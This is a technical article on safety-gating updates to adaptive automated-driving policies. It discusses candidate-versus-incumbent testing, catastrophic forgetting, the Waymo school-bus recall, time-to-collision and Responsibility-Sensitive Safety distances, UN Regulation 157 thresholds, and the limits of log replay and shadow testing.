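# Safety gating of updates to adaptive driving policies

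## What a safety gate does and why driving updates need one

A driving policy is a function that turns what an automated vehicle perceives into a planned path or a steering and acceleration command. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how it behaves, such as a few settings in a simple controller or millions of weights in a neural network. In an adaptive driving policy, engineers or an automatic process keep adjusting these parameters to fit new driving data after the vehicle enters service.

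Every adjustment to a driving policy produces a new version, called the candidate. It would replace the version in service, called the incumbent. A safety gate is a procedure that tests the candidate and accepts or rejects it before it may drive.

Vehicles need a safety gate because the evidence that first justified putting them on the road applied to an older set of parameters. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a safety claim about any robot holds for a specific policy, body and set of operating conditions, and that adaptation can invalidate it. The same concern motivates *VerSACE*, a research project that KTH in Stockholm runs with Volvo Cars and other firms. A safety argument completed before market launch rests on assumptions that may stop holding once software updates become frequent.

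### Where the changes come from

The largest source of change is retraining on fleet logs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this process for its robotaxis. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the records of the driverless cars. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them, tests the result in simulation, and deploys it only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework. *Skill-abstracting continual reinforcement learning for safe, efficient, and comfortable autonomous driving* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar loop for car following. Connected vehicles upload driving data to a cloud server, the server retrains the policy in simulations built from those data, and the vehicles receive the updated parameters.

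Engineers can also update a policy after a human takes over from it, which is called a disengagement. The recording is unusually useful because it contains both the policy's mistake and the person's correction. Engineers usually then fine-tune the policy, which means training the existing model further on a small new data set.

Updates can also adapt a driving policy to one driver's habits. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) started with a speed controller that always kept to the legal limit. After each drive, their algorithm blended the driver's pedal use into the controller's speed profile and copied changes to the set speed directly. In a simulator study with 43 people, mean satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5 and the share of driving time with an intervention active fell from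 about 55% to 23%, as the study had intended. But the adapted controller could now exceed the legal limit wherever the driver had done so before. It had also learned some interventions that drivers never intended, and they found these irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues suggest sorting the interventions before learning from them, which would help but would leave the resulting speed profile unchecked.

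### From a disengagement to a candidate

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process from a takeover to a redeployed policy for autonomous buses on fixed routes. The name stands for disengagement-triggered contrastive continual learning.

The buses start with a policy that learned to imitate human driving from about a million recorded samples. In service, the system logs a disengagement when 30 consecutive frames under automated control are followed by 20 under manual control. Many disengagements are unrelated to the policy's quality, so the team replayed them in simulation and kept 756 cases in which the policy consistently failed.

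The next stage creates more training examples, because 756 cases are few. Software makes safe variants of each recording, for instance by shifting the bus slightly or removing road users that do not affect its decision. It also makes unsafe variants by inserting a slow vehicle ahead or pushing the bus towards a collision. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. The first grows when the policy departs from the human's correction, the second when the network's internal representation of a scene is closer to that of the unsafe variant than to that of the safe one, and the third as the new policy moves away from the policy it would replace.

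This training produces a candidate policy, which Yang and colleagues validate on what they call "safety gates", a set of ordinary driving scenarios and a set of past disengagements. If the candidate passes, the fleet receives it. Otherwise, the current policy stays in service and the buses keep logging data for the next attempt.

The results come from simulations of four policies on more than 2,500 scenarios, each a past disengagement. Higher values are better in every column.

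| Policy | Overall score | Collisions (%) | Stays in drivable area (%) | Time-to-collision | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 44.56 | 94.61 | 98.64 | 42.87 | 61.28 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 51.53 | 94.49 | 99.16 | 60.04 | 60.88 |
| Fine-tuning with safe variants | 51.23 | 94.05 | 92.22 | 60.72 | 61.00 |
| DTCCL | 69.66 | 96.48 | 99.02 | 85.67 | 58.70 |

DTCCL scores well above both the pre-trained policy and direct fine-tuning, with a slight loss of comfort. The paper's headline gain of 48.6% matches neither comparison in its own results, where the scores work out to gains of 56% over the pre-trained policy and 35% over direct fine-tuning. The results show the candidate handling situations where the incumbent had failed, but a gate must also check that it still handles the ordinary driving the incumbent could manage. The procedure includes a set of ordinary scenarios for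 this purpose, though Yang and colleagues publish no scores on it and state no pass mark.

### Why a better average can hide new failures

In the third row of the table, fine-tuning with safe variants raised the overall score by almost seven points over the pre-trained policy. On the same test set, however, compliance with the drivable area fell from 98.64% to 92.22%, so the failure rate rose from 1.4% to 7.8%. A gate that checked only the overall score would accept this candidate.

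A common cause of such losses is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores all of its behaviour in shared parameters. Training on new examples adjusts these parameters to reduce the error on those examples, so without a safeguard, the network can lose skills that the new examples don't require. Chen and colleagues add that driving data make this worse because common situations far outnumber rare ones.

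RecogDrive is a driving model fine-tuned from a general model of images and text. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that it overlooked curbs and rocks that the general model had recognised, and planned unsafe paths as a result. More training does not necessarily restore a lost skill. In *MindDrive* (2025), the model's success rate fell from 55% to 45% after extra rounds of training, a drop the paper attributes to forgetting.

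An average pass rate can hide new failures because gains and losses cancel. Suppose an incumbent policy passes 940 of 1,000 test scenarios and a candidate passes 955. The candidate may have fixed 15 scenarios and broken none, or it may have fixed 40 and broken 25. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flips" for cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. In driving tests, the equivalent is a pass-to-fail case, a scenario that the incumbent passes and the candidate fails.

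Gains and losses from updates can cancel almost perfectly. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated a driving planner on seven groups of scenarios in turn, then compared its final performance on each earlier group with its performance just after learning that group. Over twelve runs and 576 such comparisons, 116 went from pass to fail and 117 from fail to pass. The verdict flipped in 40% of comparisons, but the net change was only one additional pass. Some of the flips are training noise, since two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios, but anyone who saw only the net figure would still conclude that almost nothing had changed.

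An update can also undo safe behaviour without any forgetting. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the behaviour appeared only with that release. It affected 3,067 vehicles and led to 12 citations and no collisions. The change to one component had made a previously harmless rule in another dangerous, and as far as the report shows, no network had lost a skill through fine-tuning.

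Waymo had a gate at the time. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria and a governance structure that the company applies before safety-relevant software updates. Monitoring on the road revealed the fault, and the recall report does not explain why testing before release missed it. The fix may also have been incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

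### A gate for a car-following policy

For example, a policy might follow the vehicle ahead on a motorway and adjust its gap and braking response from experience. Its gate requires a time-to-collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) of at least 3 seconds and a speed within the posted limit. A separate runtime guard intervenes if time-to-collision falls to 1.5 seconds while the car is driving. These thresholds are illustrative and don't come from any standard or manufacturer.

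Suppose drivers keep pressing the accelerator because the car follows too far behind and other vehicles cut into the gap. The learning process then produces a candidate policy that follows more closely and brakes later.

The gate needs the candidate, with its parameters frozen so that the version tested is the one that will drive, and the incumbent for comparison. It also needs measurable limits, which together make up the safety envelope, and scenarios that represent the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the vehicle is approved to drive.

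The gate then runs both versions through the scenarios, mostly in closed-loop tests, where the policy drives in simulation and its actions change what happens next. In one scenario, a van travelling at 22 metres per second pulls out in front of the car, which is travelling at 30. The incumbent's lowest time-to-collision is 4 seconds, at a gap of 32 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second. The candidate brakes later, so its gap shrinks to 20 metres at the same closing speed, and its time-to-collision falls to 2.5 seconds. That breaks the limit, and because the incumbent passed the same scenario, it is also a pass-to-fail case.

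If the 3-second limit is absolute, the gate rejects the candidate on this one result, however well it did elsewhere, and the incumbent stays in service. Had the candidate met every limit, the gate could have accepted it as the new incumbent, with the old parameters kept in case of a rollback (a return to an earlier approved version). If there are too few tests to support either verdict, it is sensible to run more and leave the incumbent in service meanwhile.

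Wrongly accepting a bad candidate can injure someone, and a rollback does not reverse the injury, whereas wrongly refusing a good candidate delays an improvement. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that when machines learn by acting in the world, their software can be restored to an earlier state, but physical damage may persist. This is the main argument for testing a candidate before activation instead of trying it on the road and withdrawing it if it performs badly.

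### Checks during training, before activation and while driving

Safety limits can also be applied during training, where they influence which candidate emerges. DTCCL, for example, penalises moving away from the incumbent. This penalty is weighted alongside two others, so a large enough improvement on those can outweigh it, and it guarantees nothing about the finished policy. Training for the car-following example could likewise penalise every time-to-collision below 3 seconds and still produce the candidate that reached 2.5 seconds.

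The gate comes next, before activation. It tests a finished version in many scenarios, which can take hours or days, and then accepts or rejects the whole version.

A runtime guard acts on one command or trajectory at a time while the vehicle drives. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the general form, a safety filter, as a mechanism that monitors the system's state and modifies intended actions when it detects a risk. The full-scale test vehicle in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) has such a layer, which caps speed at 15 km/h during initial testing and which the learned policy cannot override. Waymo also verifies its model's trajectories with a separate layer on board the car.

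None of these makes the others redundant. In the van scenario, the candidate's time-to-collision never falls below 2.5 seconds, so the guard, set at 1.5 seconds, doesn't intervene. A fleet that relied on the guard alone would start driving with smaller safety margins and record no alarm. The gate catches that change, but only in the scenarios it tests, which may not include a ladder falling off a lorry on a wet bend. The guard can still intervene in cases the gate doesn't test.

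"Safety gating" is not a standardised term. Yang and colleagues use "safety gates" for tests that an updated policy must pass before it returns to service. In robotics, the term often refers to runtime filters instead. In *LEASH* (2026), an "action gate" computes a safety score for each proposed robot action and blocks any action that fails. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) combines a "decision gate", which screens plans, with an "action gate", which constrains or modifies low-level commands. Both gates could work as designed even if the robot's policy had been replaced without any test of the new version.

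## Writing the limits a candidate must respect

A safety gate can apply limits to a candidate's parameters or to the driving those parameters produce. A range check compares each parameter with a permitted minimum and maximum. It is almost instant and needs no simulator, but a candidate can pass it and still drive dangerously. A behaviour check runs the policy through scenarios and measures quantities such as time-to-collision (TTC) and speed.

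### Why a range check is not enough

*Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports field experiments with Talk2Drive, which lets people change how a car drives by speaking to it. The language model GPT-4 receives the request as text, along with the weather, the traffic, the speed limit and a record of the person's earlier feedback. It writes a short program that sets a target speed and two numbers controlling how far ahead along the path the steering controller aims. According to *LLM4AD* (2024), the language model only changes the configuration of established driving software, and that software steers the car along the path.

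Before the car runs a program, Talk2Drive checks that the code has a valid format and that the parameters suit the situation. For example, it blocks a program that sets a target speed above the speed limit. On the highway course of a proving ground, people who gave direct commands took over in 7% of trials, compared with 33% with a simpler system that reacted to keywords. But the parameter check also allowed settings that gave an average time to collision (TTC) of 0.94 seconds when the car went through an intersection without yielding. Cui and colleagues had set a safety threshold of 1.5 seconds, based on the time a person needs to take over and brake, and they wrongly describe the intersection result as above it. Human drivers were also below the threshold, averaging 1.14 seconds in the same manoeuvre.

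A range check also can't catch a setting that is valid but wrong for the situation. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) reran Talk2Drive's published code with four language models and 30 spoken commands. One model refused the command "Stop here please". When the speech recogniser returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", another model chose a lane change to the left. The slowest response took 105 seconds. A lane change to the left is a valid command, and a speed chosen for traffic 105 seconds earlier may well be legal. Thirty commands are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, and newer models have since replaced all four.

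Parameter values that are each safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose the car-following policy has two adjustable parameters: the time gap it keeps, from 0.8 to 2 seconds, and its hardest braking, from 4 to 6 m/s². Both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s when the one in front brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in 75 metres. The car behind starts braking half a second later.

| Time gap | Braking | Room to stop | Distance needed | Result |
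|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 m/s² | 135 m | 127.5 m | Stops with 7.5 m to spare |
| 0.8 s | 6 m/s² | 99 m | 90 m | Stops with 9 m to spare |
| 0.8 s | 4 m/s² | 99 m | 127.5 m | Collides |

All three settings are within both ranges. Narrowing the ranges doesn't solve this, because any two ranges that allow both safe settings also allow the unsafe one, the short gap with gentle braking. A policy can easily learn that combination if drivers dislike both long gaps and hard stops.

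In a neural network, a single weight has no meaning in terms of driving, so no sensible range can be set for it and the safety limits have to apply to behaviour. A range check is still worth running as a quick first filter, because it catches corrupted files and typing errors.

### Three measures of a closing gap

Let *d* be the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres, *v* the car's own speed and *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, both in metres per second. Three common measures are:

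- TTC = d / (v − u), when v is greater than u
- Time headway = d / v
- Required deceleration = (v − u)² / 2d, when v is greater than u

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until contact if both vehicles hold their speed. Time headway is the time the car needs to reach the point where the rear of the vehicle ahead is now, so it has a value even when the gap isn't shrinking. Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just bring the car down to the other vehicle's speed before contact, assuming the car brakes at once and the other vehicle doesn't slow down. It equals (v − u)² / (2d), where v is the car's speed, u is the other vehicle's speed and d is the gap between them. If the car takes ρ seconds to respond, the gap first shrinks by (v − u)ρ metres, and the required deceleration becomes (v − u)² / [2(d − (v − u)ρ)].

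With no allowance for response time, the required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision (TTC). A fixed TTC limit therefore permits situations that require very different braking. At a TTC of 3 seconds, a car closing at 8 m/s needs to brake at 1.3 m/s², while one closing on a stationary queue at 25 m/s needs to brake at 4.2 m/s².

*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021) raises a related objection to a draft European rule for lane changes. The rule required a TTC of at least 4 seconds to any vehicle approaching from behind in the new lane. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, it requires no gap. If their speeds differ by 1 m/s, it requires a gap of 4 metres, whether they are travelling at 5 m/s or 25 m/s. But a car moving at 20 km/h in city traffic would need a gap of 33 metres to pull out in front of one doing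 50 km/h, and such gaps are rare.

Elli and Weast propose a threshold that rises with speed: (v + u) / 2β + ρ, where β is the braking that both vehicles can achieve and ρ is the response time. With braking of 6 m/s² and no response time, the threshold is 4 seconds when both vehicles are travelling at about 24 m/s and 0.8 seconds at 5 m/s. This fixes the scaling, but no TTC threshold can flag a car that follows too closely at the same speed as the vehicle ahead, because there is no TTC when the gap isn't shrinking. A car 3 metres behind a lorry, with both travelling at 25 m/s, would pass this test and the 3-second limit in the car-following example. A gate that uses TTC therefore also needs a limit on headway or distance.

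### The minimum distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

TTC and required deceleration assume that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes that it may brake hard at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the aim of RSS as a set of rules with a mathematical proof that a vehicle following them avoids collisions.

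For two vehicles in one lane, RSS imagines a specific bad sequence. The vehicle ahead brakes at up to *B*. The car behind accelerates at up to *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at *b* or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the car still doesn't hit the vehicle ahead. The smallest such gap is

d(min) = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative.

For example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s, 20 metres behind another at 20 m/s. The assumed values are a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and braking of 8 m/s² for the lead car.

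| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance covered during the response time at the current speed | 25 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if the car is accelerating meanwhile | 1 m |
| (v + aρ)² / 2b | Braking distance from the speed it has then reached, 27 m/s | 91.1 m |
| u² / 2B | Distance the vehicle ahead covers before it stops, subtracted | 25 m |
| d(min) | Minimum safe gap | 92.1 m |

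The TTC is 4 seconds, which is above the 3-second minimum. The required deceleration is about 0.6 m/s², which is light braking. However, the 20-metre gap is less than a quarter of what the RSS formula requires.

The answers differ because they assume different behaviour from the vehicle ahead. If it continues at 20 m/s, the car behind has plenty of time. If it instead brakes at 8 m/s², then one second later it has slowed to 12 m/s, the gap is 11 metres and the TTC is 0.85 seconds, and the car behind has only just begun to react. To avoid a collision, the car behind would then have to brake at almost 16 m/s², about twice as hard as the vehicle ahead.

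So a TTC limit can detect this danger only if the gate's test set includes a scenario in which the vehicle ahead brakes hard. RSS builds hard braking into the limit, so it flags the short gap even in a test where the vehicle ahead doesn't brake hard.

The figure of 92 metres depends heavily on the assumed values. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 92 m |
| Vehicle ahead stops instantly | 117 m |
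| No acceleration during the response time | 78 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 72 m |
| Vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s² | 67 m |
| Own braking of 8 m/s² | 47 m |

None of these changes makes 20 metres enough. That would require both vehicles to brake at 8 m/s² and the car to respond within about 0.24 seconds without accelerating in the meantime. The conclusion that the car is too close is therefore fairly robust, but the exact distance required depends largely on the values chosen.

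Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming harder braking by the vehicle ahead covers more real emergencies but makes the car drive more cautiously. In the extreme case, the car must treat every moving vehicle as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

An update to an adaptive policy can also change the braking term. Suppose a candidate never brakes harder than 3 m/s², because passengers found 4 uncomfortable. The minimum gap in the example then rises from 92 to about 122 metres. A gate that still used the incumbent's braking value would test the candidate against a gap that is too short for its gentler braking.

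Being closer than the minimum distance doesn't in itself violate RSS. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarises the scheme, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely, but one that is too close must carry out a "proper response". In the single-lane case, this means braking at *b* or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. This matters for cut-ins. If a van pulls in 20 metres ahead, no policy could have kept a 92-metre gap, so a gate that treated the RSS distance as an absolute minimum would reject every candidate. The gate should instead test whether the car brakes as required.

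### Speed limits as a test

Speed seems the easiest limit to write. Longoria, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Definitions, Verification, and Demonstration of Real-time Safety Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* that the public already accepts speed as an indicator of safety. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires automated lane-keeping systems to obey the traffic rules of the country they are in and to stay at or below 130 km/h. They must also slow down for tight bends and bad weather, so the safe speed is sometimes well below the posted limit.

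The gate should score the car against the posted limit, which is the one on the sign, rather than the mapped limit stored in the car's map or the perceived limit its cameras have read. The three usually agree, but temporary limits can make them differ. Suppose roadworks reduce a motorway limit from 120 to 80 km/h, the map still has 120, and spray hides the sign from the camera. A gate that takes its limit from the map would pass a car doing 120 through the works. The designer of a simulated scenario always knows the posted limit, so the gate can score against it, but it should still give the policy the outdated map and the obscured sign. If the car then speeds, the recorded inputs show whether the policy received the correct limit.

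Temporary limits also test whether the policy starts braking early enough. Slowing from 120 to 80 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes about 154 metres, so a policy that starts braking only at the sign exceeds the limit for that distance into the roadworks. A candidate that has learned to brake later may therefore break the limit where the incumbent did not.

The gate also needs a tolerance and a maximum duration, because measured speed fluctuates and a car can drift over the limit on a downhill stretch. For example, a rule might allow up to 2 km/h above the limit for no more than 1 second at a time. The duration prevents the car from speeding slightly all day, and the tolerance caps its speed during that second. This matters more for an adaptive policy, which will tend to use whatever tolerance the rule leaves if training rewards shorter journeys.

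Talk2Drive's check compares the target speed in a new program with the speed limit. The car's actual speed can still overshoot the target, and a target that was legal when the person spoke may be illegal after the next sign. This is another reason to apply the rule to the speed measured during the drive instead of the target speed.

### Turning a limit into a margin

A simulated drive produces thousands of measurements, but the gate needs one result per limit. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating conditions on quantities that change over time, reduces the measurements to a signed margin for each limit instead of a pass or fail. The margin is positive if the drive met the condition and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much.

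Calculating the margin starts with turning each basic condition into a subtraction, so "TTC of at least 3 seconds" becomes TTC minus 3. If the condition must always hold, the margin is the smallest value over the whole drive. If it only has to hold at some point within a time window, the margin is the largest value in that window. When two conditions must both hold, their combined margin is the smaller of the two, and when either is enough, it is the larger.

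In the earlier van scenario, the incumbent's lowest TTC was 4 seconds and the candidate's was 2.5, so their margins against the 3-second limit are +1 second and −0.5 seconds. Margins are useful even when both versions pass. A candidate with a margin of +0.1 seconds meets the limit, but has only a tenth of the incumbent's margin.

TTC has no value when the gap isn't shrinking, which makes it awkward to use directly. Multiplying by the closing speed turns the condition into d − 3(v − u) ≥ 0, with the margin in metres. When the gap is growing, the closing speed is negative, so the condition always holds. At the moments of lowest TTC in the van scenario, the margin is +8 metres for the incumbent and −4 metres for the candidate.

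The example speed rule limits both the size and the duration of speeding. The car must never exceed the limit by more than 2 km/h, and it must be at or below the limit at some point in every one-second window. Suppose the limit is 120 km/h and a car doing 118 rises to 121 for 0.6 seconds, then returns to 118. The margin for the first requirement is 122 − 121 = +1 km/h. The lowest speed in every window is 118, so the margin for the second is 120 − 118 = +2 km/h. The overall margin is the smaller of the two, +1, so the car passes. If the car had stayed at 121 for five seconds, its speed would have been 121 throughout some windows. The second margin would then be 120 − 121 = −1, and the car would fail.

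Margins in different units, such as 0.5 seconds and 3 km/h, can't be compared directly. A common remedy is to divide each margin by its limit. In the van scenario with a posted limit of 120 km/h, the candidate's TTC margin becomes −0.17 and its speed margin +0.10, so the combined result is the smaller value, −0.17. Longoria and colleagues suggest a similar ratio for motorway lane changes, dividing sideways acceleration by the maximum the road allows and treating a value approaching 1 as a warning. Scaling affects which limit appears closest to failing, but it can't turn a fail into a pass.

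The margin for a condition that must always hold depends only on the worst moment, so a dip of a tenth of a second, which sensor noise can cause, counts the same as one lasting 20 seconds. Engineers can write a duration into the rule, as with speed, but then they have to justify the duration too.

### Where published thresholds come from

The best-known published threshold is the cut-in criterion in the UN regulation. An automated lane-keeping system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead of it if

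TTC > (v − u) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The regulation measures this TTC when the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The duty applies only if the intruding vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. This wording took effect in January 2023, and GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a later supplement as adopted.

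The formula is equivalent to a limit on required deceleration. A car that responds after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² uses up 0.35(v − u) metres of the gap before braking and (v − u)² / 12 metres while braking. Dividing the total by the closing speed, v − u, gives the threshold. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) interprets the formula the same way and uses it to define a simulated driver with the same response time and braking.

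The terms were negotiated. GRVA's *ALKS* (2020), a record from the UN working party on automated vehicles, shows that they were still unsettled in February 2020, when Germany presented a paper explaining the reasons for the cut-in requirements. The working party revised the text that week to reach a consensus. Recorded traffic is little help in choosing such values. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) extracted 136 cut-ins and 38 cases of a braking lead vehicle from highD, a set of German motorway recordings. The hardest braking was 3.3 m/s², well below the 6 m/s² that the regulation specifies for track tests.

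Elli and Weast criticise the 0.3-metre reference point, which also appeared in the European draft, as arbitrary. They argue that a system that tracked the other vehicle's sideways speed could recognise a cut-in much earlier, and that some dangerous everyday situations never meet the condition.

Copying the formula into a gate as a minimum TTC would be a mistake. For a van that is 8 m/s slower, the threshold is 1.02 seconds, or a gap of about 8 metres. A crash counts as avoidable above that threshold, but good driving stays far above it. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) nevertheless labels a vehicle unsafe if its TTC falls below the threshold. A gate with that check would have accepted the candidate whose TTC fell to 2.5 seconds, and also one whose TTC fell to 1.1.

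Other published values likewise have their own purposes:

| Source | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | TTC of 2 s | Point at which a model of a careful human driver recognises danger from a cut-in |
| United Nations | Headway of 1.0 s at 7 km/h, rising to 1.6 s at 60 km/h | Minimum following distance for cars |
| United Nations | Required deceleration of 5 m/s² | Point at which a collision risk counts as imminent |
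| United Nations | Deceleration of 3 m/s² | Most braking that a regular lane change may force on a vehicle behind |
| Draft EU rule, in Elli and Weast | TTC of 4 s | Gap to a vehicle approaching from behind after a lane change |
| Cui and colleagues | TTC of 1.5 s | Time for a person to take over and brake |

Even values with the same purpose can differ. At 60 km/h, the UN minimum following distance is 26.7 metres, while the RSS formula gives 44 metres with the values assumed above and both vehicles at that speed. Above 60 km/h, the regulation defers to national rules on following distance. Whoever writes the limits for a gate therefore has to record each threshold's purpose and the response time and braking it assumes. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the threshold still fits after an update changes the response time or braking.

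### When the system learns its own envelope

The limits described so far stay fixed while the policy changes. In *PEDRA*, Tian and Shi instead have the car learn its safety envelope from a person's driving. Their system observes 5 to 15 minutes of driving and works out how much space that person likes to keep in front, behind and on each side. These four distances become limits for the planning software, and they increase on any side where the system detects a risk. To keep a bold driver's envelope from becoming dangerous, Tian and Shi set minimum distances: the RSS distance in front, 1 metre behind and 0.8 metres on each side.

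PEDRA was trained on three driving styles and tested in simulation. The hardest tests used 44 routes on which the underlying planner had consistently crashed. The comparison system, Driver2Vec, adjusts only the throttle and brake to suit the driver.

| System | Routes with a collision | Share of time in violation of RSS |
|---|---|---|
| Driver2Vec | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| PEDRA, cautious driver | 53.0% | 7.3% |
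| PEDRA, moderate driver | 56.8% | 16.0% |
| PEDRA, bold driver | 85.3% | 30.3% |

A cautious driver's envelope made the car much safer. With the bold driver's envelope, the car had collisions on slightly more routes than the comparison system did, but fewer collisions per route on average (0.86 against 0.98). Tian and Shi regard this as the expected result of reproducing a bold style faithfully, but for a safety gate it means the candidate has learned to be unsafe.

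The bold version violated RSS 30% of the time even though its envelope could never shrink below the RSS distance in front. The minimum applies only to the envelope, which doesn't fully control the car. When another vehicle enters the envelope, the system blends the planner's command with a safer one according to the level of threat, so the car can remain too close for a while. Other vehicles can also move into the space. The minimum is in effect a range check on four parameters, with the same weakness as Talk2Drive's check.

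Their measure of how well an envelope matches the driver would not reveal the problem either, because it is a cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two sets of distances and ignores their size. An envelope of 40 metres in front, 10 behind and 2 on each side gets a perfect score against one of 20, 5, 1 and 1, so an update could halve every margin without changing the score.

If the gate took its limits from the learned envelope, a candidate could pass by loosening them. Suppose the car-following policy learns from a driver who often follows closely, and the update lowers both the gap and the TTC limit, the latter from 3 seconds to 2. If the candidate's TTC falls to 2.5 seconds, it now passes, although the same driving would have failed under the old limit. To prevent this, the gate has to treat a learned envelope as part of the candidate and keep its own limits where the learning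 process can't change them. Those limits can still vary with conditions. For example, engineers can write a rule in advance that requires a longer minimum distance on a wet road. A driver's habits can then make the car more cautious than the gate's limits require, but can't make it less cautious than that.

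## Testing the candidate against the policy in service

Running the current policy through the same tests as the candidate shows which failures are new. If both fail a scenario, the vehicle already had that weakness, and refusing the update won't remove it. If only the candidate fails, the team can avoid the failure by keeping the current policy in service.

### The procedure

The team first freezes both versions, fixing the weights and everything else that affects the output, including the code, the map and the controller settings. Training software often keeps a running average of the weights beside the latest values, and the two sets can produce different driving, so the team has to test the set that the fleet will receive. Some planners also use random numbers. Diffusion Planner, for instance, refines random noise into a trajectory, so the team has to use the same random seed in every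 test.

Both versions then drive the same scenarios from the same starting positions. In the van scenario, the van pulls out at the same moment and speed for each version, so any difference in outcome comes from the policy. The runtime guard stays off for this comparison because its interventions could hide one.

Next, the gate scores each limit separately, recording the margins and counting the pass-to-fail cases, because a count of whole scenarios can miss a new failure. Suppose the incumbent speeds through some roadworks but keeps a TTC of 4 seconds, while the candidate obeys the speed limit but breaches the TTC limit by letting TTC fall to 2.5 seconds. Both versions fail the scenario, so only the count by limit shows the new TTC failure.

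Even successful updates commonly make results worse in some scenes. In *CARE-Drive*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) added two modules to a driving model to correct the position and heading of its planned paths. The average score rose from 86.5 to 88.8 out of 100. In a random sample of the test scenes, the time-to-collision (TTC) result improved in 167 and got worse in 84, about a third of the scenes where it changed.

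The test set also needs some scenarios that are never used for training. Teams tend to turn failures into training data, as DTCCL does with disengagements, but passing a scenario is weak evidence of general ability once the policy has trained on it. Scenarios from the same drive share a road, the weather and often the same vehicles, so the team should assign whole recordings to either training or testing. Engineers can also fit an update to a held-out scenario without training on it, by repeatedly adjusting the update until it passes, so the held-out scenarios eventually need replacing.

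### What each kind of test can reveal

The four available kinds of test differ mainly in what happens when the candidate departs from what the recorded or incumbent driver did.

| Test | If the candidate acts differently | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The recording continues unchanged | Large errors, across thousands of scenes at low cost | The consequences of the candidate's own actions |
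| Closed-loop simulation | The simulated car moves, and traffic may react | Speeding, near misses and collisions that develop over several seconds | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Track test | The real car moves | Real braking, tyre grip, sensor errors and computing delays | All but a few staged situations |
| Shadow running | The incumbent keeps driving | Disagreements, software faults and unfamiliar inputs in live traffic | What the candidate's commands would have led to |

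Log replay is an open-loop test. The candidate plans a path from recorded data, and a program compares it with the path the recorded driver took. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the two paths at matching times. A plan that puts the car 4 metres too close to a van ahead scores the same as one that puts it 4 metres too far back. The recording also returns the car to the recorded driver's position at every new frame, so the test never shows whether the policy can recover from its own mistakes.

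In shadow running, the candidate computes commands on a real vehicle in live traffic while the incumbent drives, so this is also an open-loop test. If a van pulls out and the incumbent brakes at a gap of 32 metres, a candidate that would have waited until 20 metres logs no braking command, because the gap never gets that small. From the log alone, engineers can't tell whether the candidate would have braked 1.5 seconds later than the incumbent or not at all. To find out, they can recreate the moment in a closed-loop simulation and let the candidate drive.

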